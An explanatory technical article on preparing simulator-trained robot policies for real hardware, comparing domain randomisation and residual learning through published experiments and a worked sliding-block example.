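# Domain randomisation and residual learning: preparing simulator-trained agents for effects the simulator leaves out

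## Why policies trained in a simulator fail on the real system

A controller that performs well in simulation can still fail on hardware, because the simulator describes the real world imperfectly. Domain randomisation and residual learning are two ways to prepare a robot or other automated agent for this mismatch. Domain randomisation trains one controller on many versions of the simulator, with settings drawn at random. Residual learning uses measurements of the mismatch to learn a correction. How much either method helps depends on the kind of error in the simulator.

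A simulator is a program that uses a system's current state and an action to compute the state a moment later. For a walking robot, the state contains the joint angles, joint speeds and body position, and the action is usually a set of target angles for the joints. A policy is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm runs the policy, scores the result with a number called the reward (higher for keeping to a commanded speed, lower for falling over), and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

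*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that learning a stable two-legged gait by reinforcement learning takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with falls, worn parts and a person on hand for every reset. Simulated robots don't break, and thousands of them can run at once. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a 2022 result in which Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of simulation, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

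### The residual

Write s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for the state one step later. The simulator computes

s′ = f_sim(s, a; θ)

where θ is its list of parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The real system follows some rule of its own,

s′ = f(s, a)

which nobody can write down in full. An experimenter can only sample it, by running the robot and recording what happens. The residual is the difference between the two:

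r(s, a) = f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a; θ)

The sign follows *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019), which defines a discrepancy as the observed value minus the modelled one.

In this notation, s is the complete state, but in practice it leaves out some variables that affect how the system responds. For example, a hot motor and a cold one can have the same angle and speed but respond differently to the same command. When that happens, no function of s and a alone can capture the residual exactly.

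"Reality gap" usually means the difference between a simulator and the real system, in behaviour or in performance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for the mismatch between the environments, and defines a "performance gap" as the absolute difference between the total reward a given policy earns in simulation and in reality. A tiny mismatch can make a policy fail, while a large one has no effect if the policy never encounters it. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising a simulated humanoid by 2 mm cut the force between its feet and the ground by about half.

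Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit errors in the simulator, since a motion that works only because of a modelling error earns reward like any other. Fey and colleagues trained a humanoid policy to imitate a recorded jump, and it transferred to hardware. They then trained it further, in the same uncorrected simulator, to jump higher, and the new policy failed on landing. They cautiously interpret this as a sign that the policy had come to depend on errors in the simulated motors. The average size of the residual over ordinary motions can therefore be a poor guide to its size on the motions a policy learns to use.

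### Parametric and structural error

A simulator error is parametric if some setting θ of the existing parameters would remove it, so that f_sim(s, a; θ) = f(s, a) for every state and action that matters. It is structural if no such θ exists because the effect is missing from the equations. Shi's Stanford course lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* makes the same distinction between "parametric" and "non-parametric" mismatches.

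In the simplest parametric error, the equation includes the mass but its value is wrong. A wrong coefficient of friction between foot and floor is another parametric error. Structural errors are more varied.

Gear friction is an example of an effect that simulators include but model too simply. Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues (2024) report in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* that MuJoCo and Isaac Gym model joint friction as a constant plus a term that grows with speed. In a real gearbox, the teeth press together harder under load, so friction also grows with the torque passing through. Modelling this requires an extra term proportional to the load. Without it, a constant that fits a lightly loaded joint is too low for a heavily loaded one.

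In a cable-driven arm, friction along the cables and their slow creep under tension change where the arm ends up. Equations for rigid links and ideal joints include neither effect. *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control Through FABRIK* (2026) includes approximations of both in the simulator but still adds a learned correction to the controller's output.

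An effect missing from the simulator, such as motor heating, can take many minutes to cause a failure on the real robot. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) ran a conventionally trained walking policy on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with a 5 kg load. The robot walked well for 19 minutes and then shut down from heat. Even with temperature added to the simulator, the policy could not easily have learned to avoid overheating, because a training episode lasts seconds and motors heat over tens of minutes. By the paper's figures, 10 W of extra heating in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about twenty degrees.

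Delay is the last common case. Aljalbout and colleagues write that most simulators let motors deliver torque the instant a command arrives, while real motors, drive electronics and communication links all lag.

Whether an error counts as structural depends on the simulator as much as on the real system. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) adds a single number for command delay to its simulator, so an error in a constant delay becomes parametric, like a wrong mass, while a delay that varies over time remains a structural error because one number can't represent it.

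### A block that does not move

A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. A simulator models a 1 kg block on a frictionless surface, so a push of F newtons produces an acceleration of F/m, where m is the mass. Mass is the simulator's only parameter. The real block has the same mass, but friction opposes it with up to 2 N at rest and with 2 N when it slides. A push must therefore exceed 2 N to move the block from rest.

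A policy trained in the simulator to accelerate the block at 1 m/s² learns to push with 1 N. On the real surface, 1 N is below the threshold, so the block does not move. With a time step of 0.1 s, the simulator predicts a speed of 0.1 m/s after one step, but the true speed is zero, so the residual is −0.1 m/s.

Changing the mass would not have corrected the prediction. Under the same push, masses between 0.5 and 2 kg give accelerations between 2 and 0.5 m/s², and no finite mass gives the correct value of zero, so the error is structural. If the designers had included a friction term and set it to zero, the same failure would have been parametric, and they could have fixed it by changing that one number.

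Under a 4 N push, the real block accelerates at 2 m/s², as a frictionless 2 kg block would. Under 10 N, it accelerates at 8 m/s², as a frictionless 1.25 kg block would. A simulator without friction can therefore match the real block by using a wrong mass, provided the push hardly varies. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior*. They choose "effective" parameter values, which may differ from the measured physical ones, so that the simulator reproduces real behaviour despite what it omits. The block example suggests that such values work only for pushes similar to those used to choose them, and that no mass works for pushes below 2 N, because friction then keeps the real block still.

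### Fitting the parameters

System identification means choosing the simulator's parameters θ so that it reproduces recorded real data. *Towards bridging the gap* does this for legged robots. The experimenters hold the robot off the ground, move its legs and record the joint angles. They then run 4,096 simulations in parallel, each with different parameters, and an evolutionary search repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between simulated and recorded angles. Each joint has four unknowns (inertia, damping, friction and a constant sensor offset) and the whole robot shares one delay, so a robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters to fit.

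The method can fit only the parameters chosen for it. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) explicitly assumes that the main discrepancy between the simulator and the real system lies in those parameters. Ségas and colleagues used this procedure, which has no parameter for temperature, for the policy that led to overheating after 19 minutes.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the parameters are right. *TAM* (2026) points out that a recorded motion may exercise only part of the dynamics, so that several parameter settings explain it equally well. If the only recording of the block is a 4 N push, then 2 kg without friction and 1 kg with 2 N of friction both fit it perfectly, but they predict different accelerations for every other push. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) showed that a statistical analysis that ignores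 what the model leaves out can give parameter estimates that are both biased and over-confident.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) tests this distinction by using a simulated Go2 as the imperfect simulator and a modified copy of it as the "real" robot. In one version, the copy differed only in six numbers describing joint friction and armature (the inertia that a motor's spinning rotor adds to its joint). Fitting recovered those numbers almost exactly, and retraining with the fitted values worked about as well as retraining on the copy itself. In another version, the copy had a virtual spring attached to one rear joint. The same kind of fit failed badly. The search never settled, and the retrained policies did worse than the policy they had started from. Small neural networks that corrected the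 joint's command or its torque helped with the spring. On the purely parametric gap, they brought no benefit even at their best, because they are much harder to fit than six numbers. The spring was a structural gap only relative to friction and armature, since a simulator with a stiffness setting for that joint could have represented it.

Dao and Fern ran a sim-to-sim test, an experiment in which a second simulator stands in for the real world. *SimEX* (2026) also uses this kind of test, because the methods it compares each need too many repeated runs for hardware. It replaces the robot with an independently written simulator whose code and internal state the learning system cannot inspect. A sim-to-sim test also lets the experimenter know the true answer, as Dao and Fern did with their six numbers.

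The drawback is that the experimenter also chooses how the target differs from the training simulator. Fey and colleagues built easy, medium and hard targets by changing damping, friction, delay, sensor offset and armature by increasing amounts. Simulators already have settings for most of these quantities, so even the hard target provides little evidence about effects that nobody thought to model. *Physical AI* (2026) holds that any stand-in for real trials must be checked against the physical system, and again whenever the policies or the conditions change.

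### Three meanings of residual learning

When the parameters cannot remove the error, one can learn a correction instead. The literature uses "residual" for corrections in three different places.

A residual dynamics model corrects the simulator's prediction. It is a learned term g added to the next state:

s′ = f_sim(s, a; θ) + g(s, a)

When a 1 N push acts on the block at rest, the correction g must add −0.1 m/s to the block's simulated velocity. The simulated block then stays still, as the real one does, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator learns that accelerating the block at 1 m/s² takes 3 N.

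A residual action model, which some authors call a delta action model, corrects the simulator's input. It leaves the equations alone and changes the action that goes into them, by an amount μ:

s′ = f_sim(s, a + μ(s, a); θ)

When the policy pushes the resting block with 1 N, the correction μ is −1 N, so the simulator receives no force. When the policy pushes with 3 N, μ is −2 N and the simulator receives 1 N. Training again produces a policy that pushes with 3 N. Fey and colleagues use this method, and they transfer only the retrained policy to the robot, without the correction.

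A residual policy corrects the deployed action. An existing controller or policy π₀ keeps its output, and a learned term δ adds to it on the real machine:

a = π₀(s) + δ(s)

Here π₀ still pushes with 1 N, and the residual policy δ adds the missing 2 N to overcome the real friction. The residual action model instead subtracts force, so that the simulated block becomes as hard to move as the real one.

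Residual dynamics models and residual action models change the agent's training by changing the simulator it trains in. A residual policy leaves the training of π₀ unchanged but needs its own training, in simulation or on the robot. The names used for these methods do not always follow this distinction. Aljalbout and colleagues list two methods together under learned changes to a simulator's inputs, although only the one by Hanna and colleagues alters the simulator before the policy trains. The other, by Christiano and colleagues, trains the policy first and then translates its actions for the real robot.

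### What "unseen" can mean

Claims that a policy or a correction works in unseen conditions can refer to three quite different things.

The condition may be a new task under the same dynamics f, in which the policy visits states and actions it did not visit before. Fey and colleagues learned their correction from 6.5 minutes of walking, then used it to train running, jumping and pushing with a set force. For the block, this would mean learning a correction from pushes of up to 5 N, then using it for a task that needs 20 N.

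A policy may fail on the real system because a parameter that the simulator models takes a value outside the training range. For example, a policy trained on blocks of 0.5 to 2 kg may encounter one of 3 kg. Ségas and colleagues fitted a model of motor temperature on runs with loads of 0 and 5 kg, then tested it with loads of up to 10 kg.

A policy may also fail because of a kind of effect that is missing from the simulator's equations, its randomised settings, and the real data used to make a correction. Friction is such an effect for a policy trained in the frictionless simulator. Once someone has measured the friction and corrected for it, an elastic cord that pulls the block back harder the farther it travels would be another, because nothing in the earlier recordings depended on how far the block had moved.

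## The case for training on many randomised simulators

Neither system identification nor a learned correction can prepare a policy for an unexpected elastic cord. Supporters of domain randomisation regard such surprises as normal. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) point out that even after careful system identification, simulators leave out bending parts, play between gear teeth, wear and fluid motion. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) think it infeasible to consider every parameter that might differ between a simulator and reality.

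A designer who cannot simulate the real system exactly can still train one policy on many different simulated systems. Tobin and colleagues suggest that, with enough variety, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". The policy does not need to have trained on the real robot's exact friction or delay, as long as it has trained on so many values of each that it does not depend on any particular one.

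Training on varied simulators also makes it harder for a policy to exploit one simulator's errors, because a motion that depends on those errors fails in many of the others. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) give this as a reason for the method in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*.

In its pure form, domain randomisation needs no real data. Nobody has to run a half-trained policy on expensive hardware, and the result doesn't depend on which motions someone recorded. If it works, the policy can be used on the real system without any training on real data, which is called zero-shot transfer.

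### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward in one simulator. Write R(π, θ) for the expected total reward that policy π collects in one episode when the simulator's parameters are θ. Domain randomisation adds a probability distribution p over θ and maximises the average:

J(π) = E_θ∼p [ R(π, θ) ]

The simplest p is uniform. The designer gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit, and every value in between is equally likely. Training then repeats these steps:

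1. Draw a parameter list θ from p.
2. Set the simulator to θ and run the current policy for one episode, usually without changing θ on the way.
3. Record the states, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely.
5. Return to the first step with new draws.

The policy never receives θ as an input, because nobody will know its value on the real robot. The training algorithm can still use θ. Peng and colleagues give it to a second network that estimates future reward. This speeds up learning, and the robot does not need the second network after training.

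The real system does not appear in the formula. All the designer's knowledge of it goes into p, so two designers who choose different ranges will get different policies from the same code. Because J is an average, a policy can also score well despite failing badly in a few of the simulators, if it does well in the rest.

### Early results, 2017 to 2019

The experiments that made the method popular are several years old, but current work still uses their designs. Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network on randomised simulated images to report where an object lay on a table from a single camera picture. Their simulator painted every surface with random colours, gradients or chequer patterns, varied the lights, put up to ten irrelevant objects on the table and moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. Although these pictures looked nothing like photographs, the network's average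 error on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

They also removed one kind of variety at a time. Without irrelevant objects in training, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Random pixel noise made almost no difference. So the useful kinds of variety were those that resembled ways real scenes differ from simulated ones. These results do not cover dynamics, because ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm.

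Peng and colleagues randomised 95 dynamics parameters while training a policy to push a puck to a target with a seven-joint arm. The mass of each link ranged from a quarter to four times its nominal value, joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its default, and puck friction from 0.1 to 5. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

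A policy trained without randomisation failed in all 10 of its real trials. A policy trained with randomisation and given a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy trained with randomisation but without memory succeeded in 67%. This was an early sign that part of the benefit comes from policies that can work out the current dynamics as they run.

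The most informative results came from policies trained with one parameter held fixed. Fixing the links' masses reduced success on the real arm from 89% to 64%, and fixing the puck's friction reduced it to 48%. Fixing the time between actions reduced it to 29%, and leaving out sensor noise reduced it to 25%. Each policy had only 12 to 28 trials, but varying the time between actions helped more than varying the masses, even though it only crudely imitated the delays in the arm's real controller.

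When the experimenters stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, the policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as without the packet. The packet lowered the friction, which training had varied fiftyfold, but its contents also changed the contact in ways the simulator did not represent. This is some evidence that wide randomisation can prepare a policy for an effect the simulator leaves out, at least in a slow task where the policy can correct a bad push with another one.

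Legged robots were harder to train this way. According to He and Xu, J. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the dynamics alone did not get a four-legged robot walking. Tan's team first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Researchers had to choose those ranges by hand, and a good choice can go out of date. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, using ranges that took months to tune. The policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row on the real hand. A year later the same policy averaged 4.0, presumably because the hardware and the simulator had both changed. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced the manual choice with an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation.

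Every parameter starts at a single calibrated value, so at first there is only one simulator. From time to time the algorithm picks a parameter, sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them, then widens the range by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold or narrows it if the average is below a low one. The ranges therefore grow about as fast as the policy learns to handle them. Policies that faced a wide fixed range from the start learned more slowly than those whose ranges grew gradually, and the wider the range, the longer they took.

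The team tested each policy ten times on the real hand, ending a trial if it reached 50 successes. A policy trained with the old manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the hand. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the hand. The simulated results did not predict this difference. Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of randomisation by the average logarithm of the ranges' widths. By that measure, the automatic ranges were about 1.6 times as wide as the widest ones the manually randomised policy could handle. A policy trained for much longer, with ranges about 2.1 times as wide by the same measure, averaged 32.0 successes on the hand.

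For the Rubik's Cube, an ordinary program worked out the moves and the policy only carried them out. Using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed a full sequence of 43 moves in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6 of 10. With cameras alone, it never completed the sequence. A policy trained with manually set randomisation ranges averaged 1.8 moves. The best policy trained for months, and the whole cube project used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

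The experimenters also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances but still made several moves each time. The experimenters did not count successes, so the demonstrations show little more than that the policy did not fail immediately.

Randomisation deserves only part of the credit. The team also added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and fitted the joints' movement to recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly. They started with a calibrated simulator, and the randomisation ranges widened from there.

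### Random forces in place of missing physics

Randomising a simulator's parameters varies only the effects its equations already include. Akkaya and colleagues therefore wrote extra models for effects they knew the simulator lacked, such as delay and play in the motors, and randomised those too. They also added disturbances generated by random networks to account for effects they did not know about.

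Training on many randomised simulators is justified because many missing effects act on the robot as a force would. Pinto and colleagues give the example of friction, since extra friction is the same as an extra force opposing the motion at the point of contact. A simulator that applies many different forces may therefore produce the right one without modelling its cause.

The real block weighs 1 kg and has 2 N of friction, while the simulated block has no friction. The policy must keep the block at a target speed that rises by 1 m/s every second. It can observe the block's speed, so it can push harder when the block falls behind.

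Suppose first that the designer randomises the mass between 0.5 and 2 kg. Without friction, the steady push needed is between 0.5 and 2 N, so the policy learns to push within that range. The real block does not move until the push exceeds 2 N, and it needs 3 N to keep up. Raising the maximum mass to 4 kg would teach the policy to push with up to 4 N. But the slightest push moves the block in all of those simulators, so the policy would still get no training on pushes that fail to move it.

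Now suppose the designer keeps the mass at 1 kg and adds an outside force w, drawn between −3 and 3 N at the start of each episode and then held constant. The simulated acceleration is F + w, and the push needed to keep up is 1 − w, which ranges from −2 to 4 N. To do well across these episodes, a policy must keep raising its push while the block lags and ease off when the block runs ahead.

When w is −2 N, the simulated block accelerates at F − 2, as the real one does once it slides. The two differ at rest, where a push of 1 N leaves the real block still but the simulated one slides backwards. In both cases the block is behind its target, so the policy pushes harder. Once the push passes 2 N, the real block behaves like one the policy was trained on.

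The same training covers part of the elastic cord's effect. If the cord pulls back with 1 N for every metre travelled, friction and the cord together oppose the block with 3 N after one metre, which is the limit of the training range. Up to that point, the policy has trained against every opposing force it will meet, although it was given no information about cords or friction. This is the best argument for randomising forces, and randomising mass does not give the same result, however wide the range.

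The method works in this example only because the policy can observe the block's speed. Without that observation, it would have to apply the same push in every episode. Since the random forces average to zero, the best push for hitting the target acceleration on average would still be 1 N, which would not move the real block. Random forces teach a policy to react, so they help only if it can sense a disturbance and has time to respond.

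How often the simulator redraws the force also matters. If it drew a new w every 0.1 s, the pushes would mostly cancel. Averaged over a second, the force would be within about 0.5 N of zero two-thirds of the time, and a steady drag of 2 N would almost never occur. The policy would learn to cope with jitter rather than with a steady force like friction. Random forces also can't reproduce some errors, such as a sensor reporting the wrong angle.

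### Training on the bad cases

Because J is an average, a policy can fail badly in one simulator and still score well if it does well enough in the others. Suppose one policy earns 100 in nine of ten simulators and 0 in the tenth, while another earns 80 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 90 against 80, but someone who doesn't know which simulator resembles the real robot may well prefer the second.

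Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train for that preference. They maximise the expected reward over only the worst fraction ε of simulators:

J_ε(π) = E_θ∼p [ R(π, θ) | R(π, θ) ≤ q_ε ]

where q_ε is the reward that the policy falls short of in a fraction ε of simulators. With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks it approaches the single worst case. In the example, ε = 0.1 gives the first policy a score of 0 and the second a score of 80. Finance uses the same quantity under the name conditional value at risk.

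The algorithm changes the ordinary training loop very little. It draws many parameter lists, runs one episode with each, sorts the episodes by total reward and updates the policy using only the worst ones. Doing this from the beginning made learning unstable when ε was small, because the policy had not yet found any good behaviour. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 1 and reduce it after a few rounds.

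They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses scattered around 6 hopped well across the whole tested range, and performed almost as well as each single-mass policy at the mass that policy was trained on. This suggests that robust policies don't have to be overly cautious, at least for one parameter of one simulated robot.

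Rajeswaran and colleagues also describe their policies as robust to unmodelled effects, by which they mean physical parameters that differ in the target and that were not varied in training. Such errors are parametric, as when a friction coefficient is left out of the randomisation.

Pinto and colleagues replace the random draw with an opponent. A second policy, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the robot, such as a foot or the torso, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. With ν for the adversary's policy, training seeks

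max_π min_ν R(π, ν)

where R now stands for the robot's expected total reward when ν supplies the forces. The two take turns. The robot's policy trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed robot, and so on. The adversary finds hard cases that random draws might take very long to produce. In the hopper task it learned to pull the foot upwards while it touched the ground, which reduces friction, although nobody had told it that friction mattered. A limit on its force takes the place of ε, because an adversary with unlimited strength could always win and the robot would learn nothing.

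They trained policies for five simulated robots at standard mass and friction, then changed the mass for four of the robots and the friction for three. The policies trained against an adversary generally kept much more of their reward than ordinary ones did. This supports using forces as a substitute for varying mass and friction, because training had varied neither. However, they tested only whether forces prepare a policy for changed parameters, not the reverse, and they applied both the forces and the parameter changes in the same simulator.

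Later work found that such training is hard to control. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how an adversary can learn faster than the robot and overwhelm it with disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the two-player training can fail to settle even when the dynamics are linear, which is about the simplest case. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that this training can also produce overly cautious policies. They change the game so that the adversary creates difficult but solvable situations.

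Training against a single adversary can also make a policy too specialised. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses the analogy of a robot that has learned to brace against one particular wind, and may lose its balance because it keeps bracing when the wind stops. The paper found that a newly trained adversary could exploit a policy trained against only one, and that training against several adversaries gave better protection.

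He and Xu conclude that planning for the worst case helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly reduces performance otherwise. That seems right, and both conditions usually hold for a robot that nobody has built yet.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Many designers have some real data and can use it to choose p. The method then depends on real data but is otherwise unchanged. System identification estimates a single best value for each parameter, whereas these methods estimate a distribution, usually a mean and a spread, and then train on it as before.

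They differ mainly in what they compare and in when they need the robot:

- SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), trains a policy on the current distribution and runs it on the real robot. It then runs the same policy in many simulators and shifts the distribution towards those whose motions resemble the real one, limiting the size of each shift. Then it trains a new policy and starts again.
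- BayRn ignores the details of the motion. It treats the limits of the ranges as dials, trains a policy for each setting, measures the reward on the real robot and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next setting.
- DROPO works from a fixed set of recordings. It puts the simulator into each recorded state, applies the recorded action and looks for the distribution that makes the recorded next states most probable.
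- DROID also uses recordings, but replays a whole sequence of actions from the start and compares the resulting motions.

SimOpt and BayRn are online methods because they need the robot again after every round of training. DROPO and DROID are offline and can learn from a person guiding the arm by hand.

Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues (2023), in *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark*, compared all four in a sim-to-sim test with a hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a walker and a humanoid. The number of unknown parameters ranged from 4 for the hopper to 30 for the humanoid. Each method could use at most five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds of motion in total.

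When the parameters were the only unknowns, SimOpt solved every task within five rounds. With noisy sensors it did worse on the humanoid, because a poor policy in an early round collected poor data, which the next round then used. BayRn did well on the hopper but could not handle many parameters in so few rounds, and the benchmark has no humanoid result for it. DROID often went wrong on the harder robots. Once the simulated walker fell over, the rest of the replay provided little information about the parameters.

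DROID also tended to shrink its distribution over simulator parameters almost to a point. It then became system identification, and the policy trained on practically one simulator.

DROPO had the highest average reward and could solve every task from a single noisy recording. Restarting from each recorded state prevented small errors from accumulating. However, the method is slower to compute, needs more tuning and assumes that someone can measure the complete state of the real robot, which is often impossible. Three of the five people who wrote the benchmark had also developed DROPO, though the code is public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

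The benchmark includes a condition with "unmodelled phenomena", in which Tiboni and colleagues set between one and seven parameters 20% too low and did not let the methods change them. DROPO again came out ahead overall, but BayRn beat the others on the hopper, probably because it optimises the real reward directly and does not need the parameters to be right. As in EPOpt, these errors are parametric. The result therefore shows that a fitted distribution can compensate for some wrong constants, but it does not show how the same methods perform when an equation is missing.

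He and Xu reported in November 2026 that designers still choose ranges largely by trial rather than by fitting them. They also describe DrEureka, a 2024 system in which a language model proposes both the reward and the ranges. Its configurations matched those of human designers, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

### Randomisation for vision-language-action models

Robot learning has moved towards vision-language-action models, neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how randomisation affects one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, which contains a seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls or placing a cup on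 a coaster. They used no real data in this training and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots.

They varied five things in the simulated scenes, separately and together. The table gives real-world success averaged over the five tasks, with at least 260 trials per task. The trials included unfamiliar backgrounds, lights and objects.

| Varied during training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
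| Irrelevant objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial factors helped most, although the table moved by at most 3 cm and the camera by at most 1 cm. Jin and colleagues suggest that this variation forces the model to connect what it sees with where the arm must go. Without it, a model can succeed in simulation by repeating much the same movement. Adding irrelevant objects alone had almost no effect, although it had a large effect on the 2017 detector. The two results needn't conflict, since ignoring clutter would do little for a policy that fails 93% of the time for other reasons.

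Changing the scene at every time step worked better than changing it once per episode. Average success rose from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for backgrounds, but by less than one point for lighting. Rapid change is therefore useful for images, whereas the forces on the block had to persist to resemble friction. A background carries no information about the task, so the model only has to learn to ignore it.

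More realistic rendering also helped, which counts against the early view that crude pictures are good enough if they vary enough. With all five factors randomised, success was 15% with the simplest rendering, 30% with basic ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene, and 38% with high-quality ray tracing. Judging by Jin and colleagues' own counts, the last improvement seems more than "marginal", as they call it, particularly for the cup task, where success rose from 23% to 41%.

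Reinforcement learning helped about as much as randomisation. A version of the model trained only to imitate demonstrations in an unvaried simulator succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. After reinforcement learning in the same simulator it reached 33.4%, and with randomised scenes 42.8%. So trial and error in a single simulator also produced much of the benefit that one might credit to variety. This may be because practice takes a policy into states that were absent from the demonstrations.

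The study provides much less evidence about dynamics, because none of the five factors changes how objects move. In a separate test, the team trained the model in a simulator with almost no gravity or friction. Average success fell from 38% to 30%, a smaller loss than the simplest rendering caused. Success at stacking bowls fell from 63% to 59%, but success at striking a block with a hammer fell from 11.5% to under 3%. The hammer task had been the weakest even with normal physics and full randomisation, with 49% success in unfamiliar simulated scenes compared with 11.5% on the real robot.

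## The case for learning the simulator's error and training against it

Domain randomisation suits a designer who has no measurements of the real system. Once the robot exists, the designer can record how its behaviour differs from the simulator's. Supporters of residual learning argue that a policy can learn more from a few minutes of these recordings than from randomised simulations, because real errors follow patterns that random variations lack. Bao and colleagues call randomisation "hardening" the policy and improving the simulator "shrinking" the gap between simulation and reality.

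In the sliding-block example, the designer trained the policy with a random outside force between −3 and 3 N. In half of the episodes this force pushed the block forward, which friction never does. In the other half, the policy had to fall behind its target speed before it could tell how hard to push. The designer could have learned from a few recorded pushes that friction always opposes the real block with 2 N once it slides. A policy trained against this friction pushes with 3 N from the first step.

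A recording of a robot's movements also reflects gear friction, delay and cable stretch, whether or not anyone suspected them. A correction fitted to the recording can therefore cover effects missing from the simulator's equations, but only those that occurred during the recording.

Dao and Fern add that randomisation never tries to close the reality gap at all, only to make policies tolerate it.

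### The training loop

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

1. Train a first policy in the uncorrected simulator, usually with enough randomisation that it can run on the robot at all.
2. Run it on the real robot and record the states and actions.
3. Set the simulator to a recorded state, apply the recorded actions and compare the simulated states with the recorded ones.
4. Train a correction that makes the difference small.
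5. Freeze the correction, insert it in the simulator and train the policy further there.
6. Run the new policy on the robot without the correction.

The policy runs on the robot without the correction, because the correction is only meant to make the simulator behave like the robot. If the correction also ran on the robot, the error would act twice. The retrained block policy pushes with 3 N, and a residual action model of −2 N would reduce that to 1 N, so the real block would not move.

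Replaying the actions in step 3 requires an accurate starting state. Fey and colleagues warn that if a replay starts with the wrong force under the robot's feet, the learned correction will compensate for that mistake instead of for errors in the simulated motors.

The difficulty of step 4 depends on what the correction changes. A correction to the simulator's predicted state has an obvious training target, the recorded state minus the simulated one. A correction to the action has no such target, because the recordings contain the result of each command but not the different command that would have produced the same result in the simulator. One could search for that command by tracing the error back through the simulator's equations, but most simulators do not allow this when objects make and break contact.

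Jeong, Kay and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, avoided the problem by treating the correction as a policy in its own right. It acts inside the simulator while the recorded actions replay, and its reward at each step is

exp(−‖Δ‖²)

where Δ is the distance between the simulated and recorded states. The reward is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they separate. Because reinforcement learning maximises the total over many steps, the correction also learns to prevent small errors from building up.

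Instead of retraining the policy in step 5, one could use the correction to adjust the old policy's actions directly. This works for the block. Under the old policy, the simulated block should receive 1 N, so the task is to find a push a for which a + μ(a) = 1. At 1 N the correction μ is −1 N, so the next push to try is 2 N. At 2 N the correction is −2 N, so the next is 3 N. At 3 N the correction is still −2 N, so the search stops at 3 N, which is the right answer.

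In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried the same search and a gradient-based version on a simulated humanoid. Both did worse than leaving the old policy unchanged, while retraining did best. They say this is because the search matches the dynamics one step at a time, ignoring what follows, and because it evaluates the correction on actions unlike any in the recordings.

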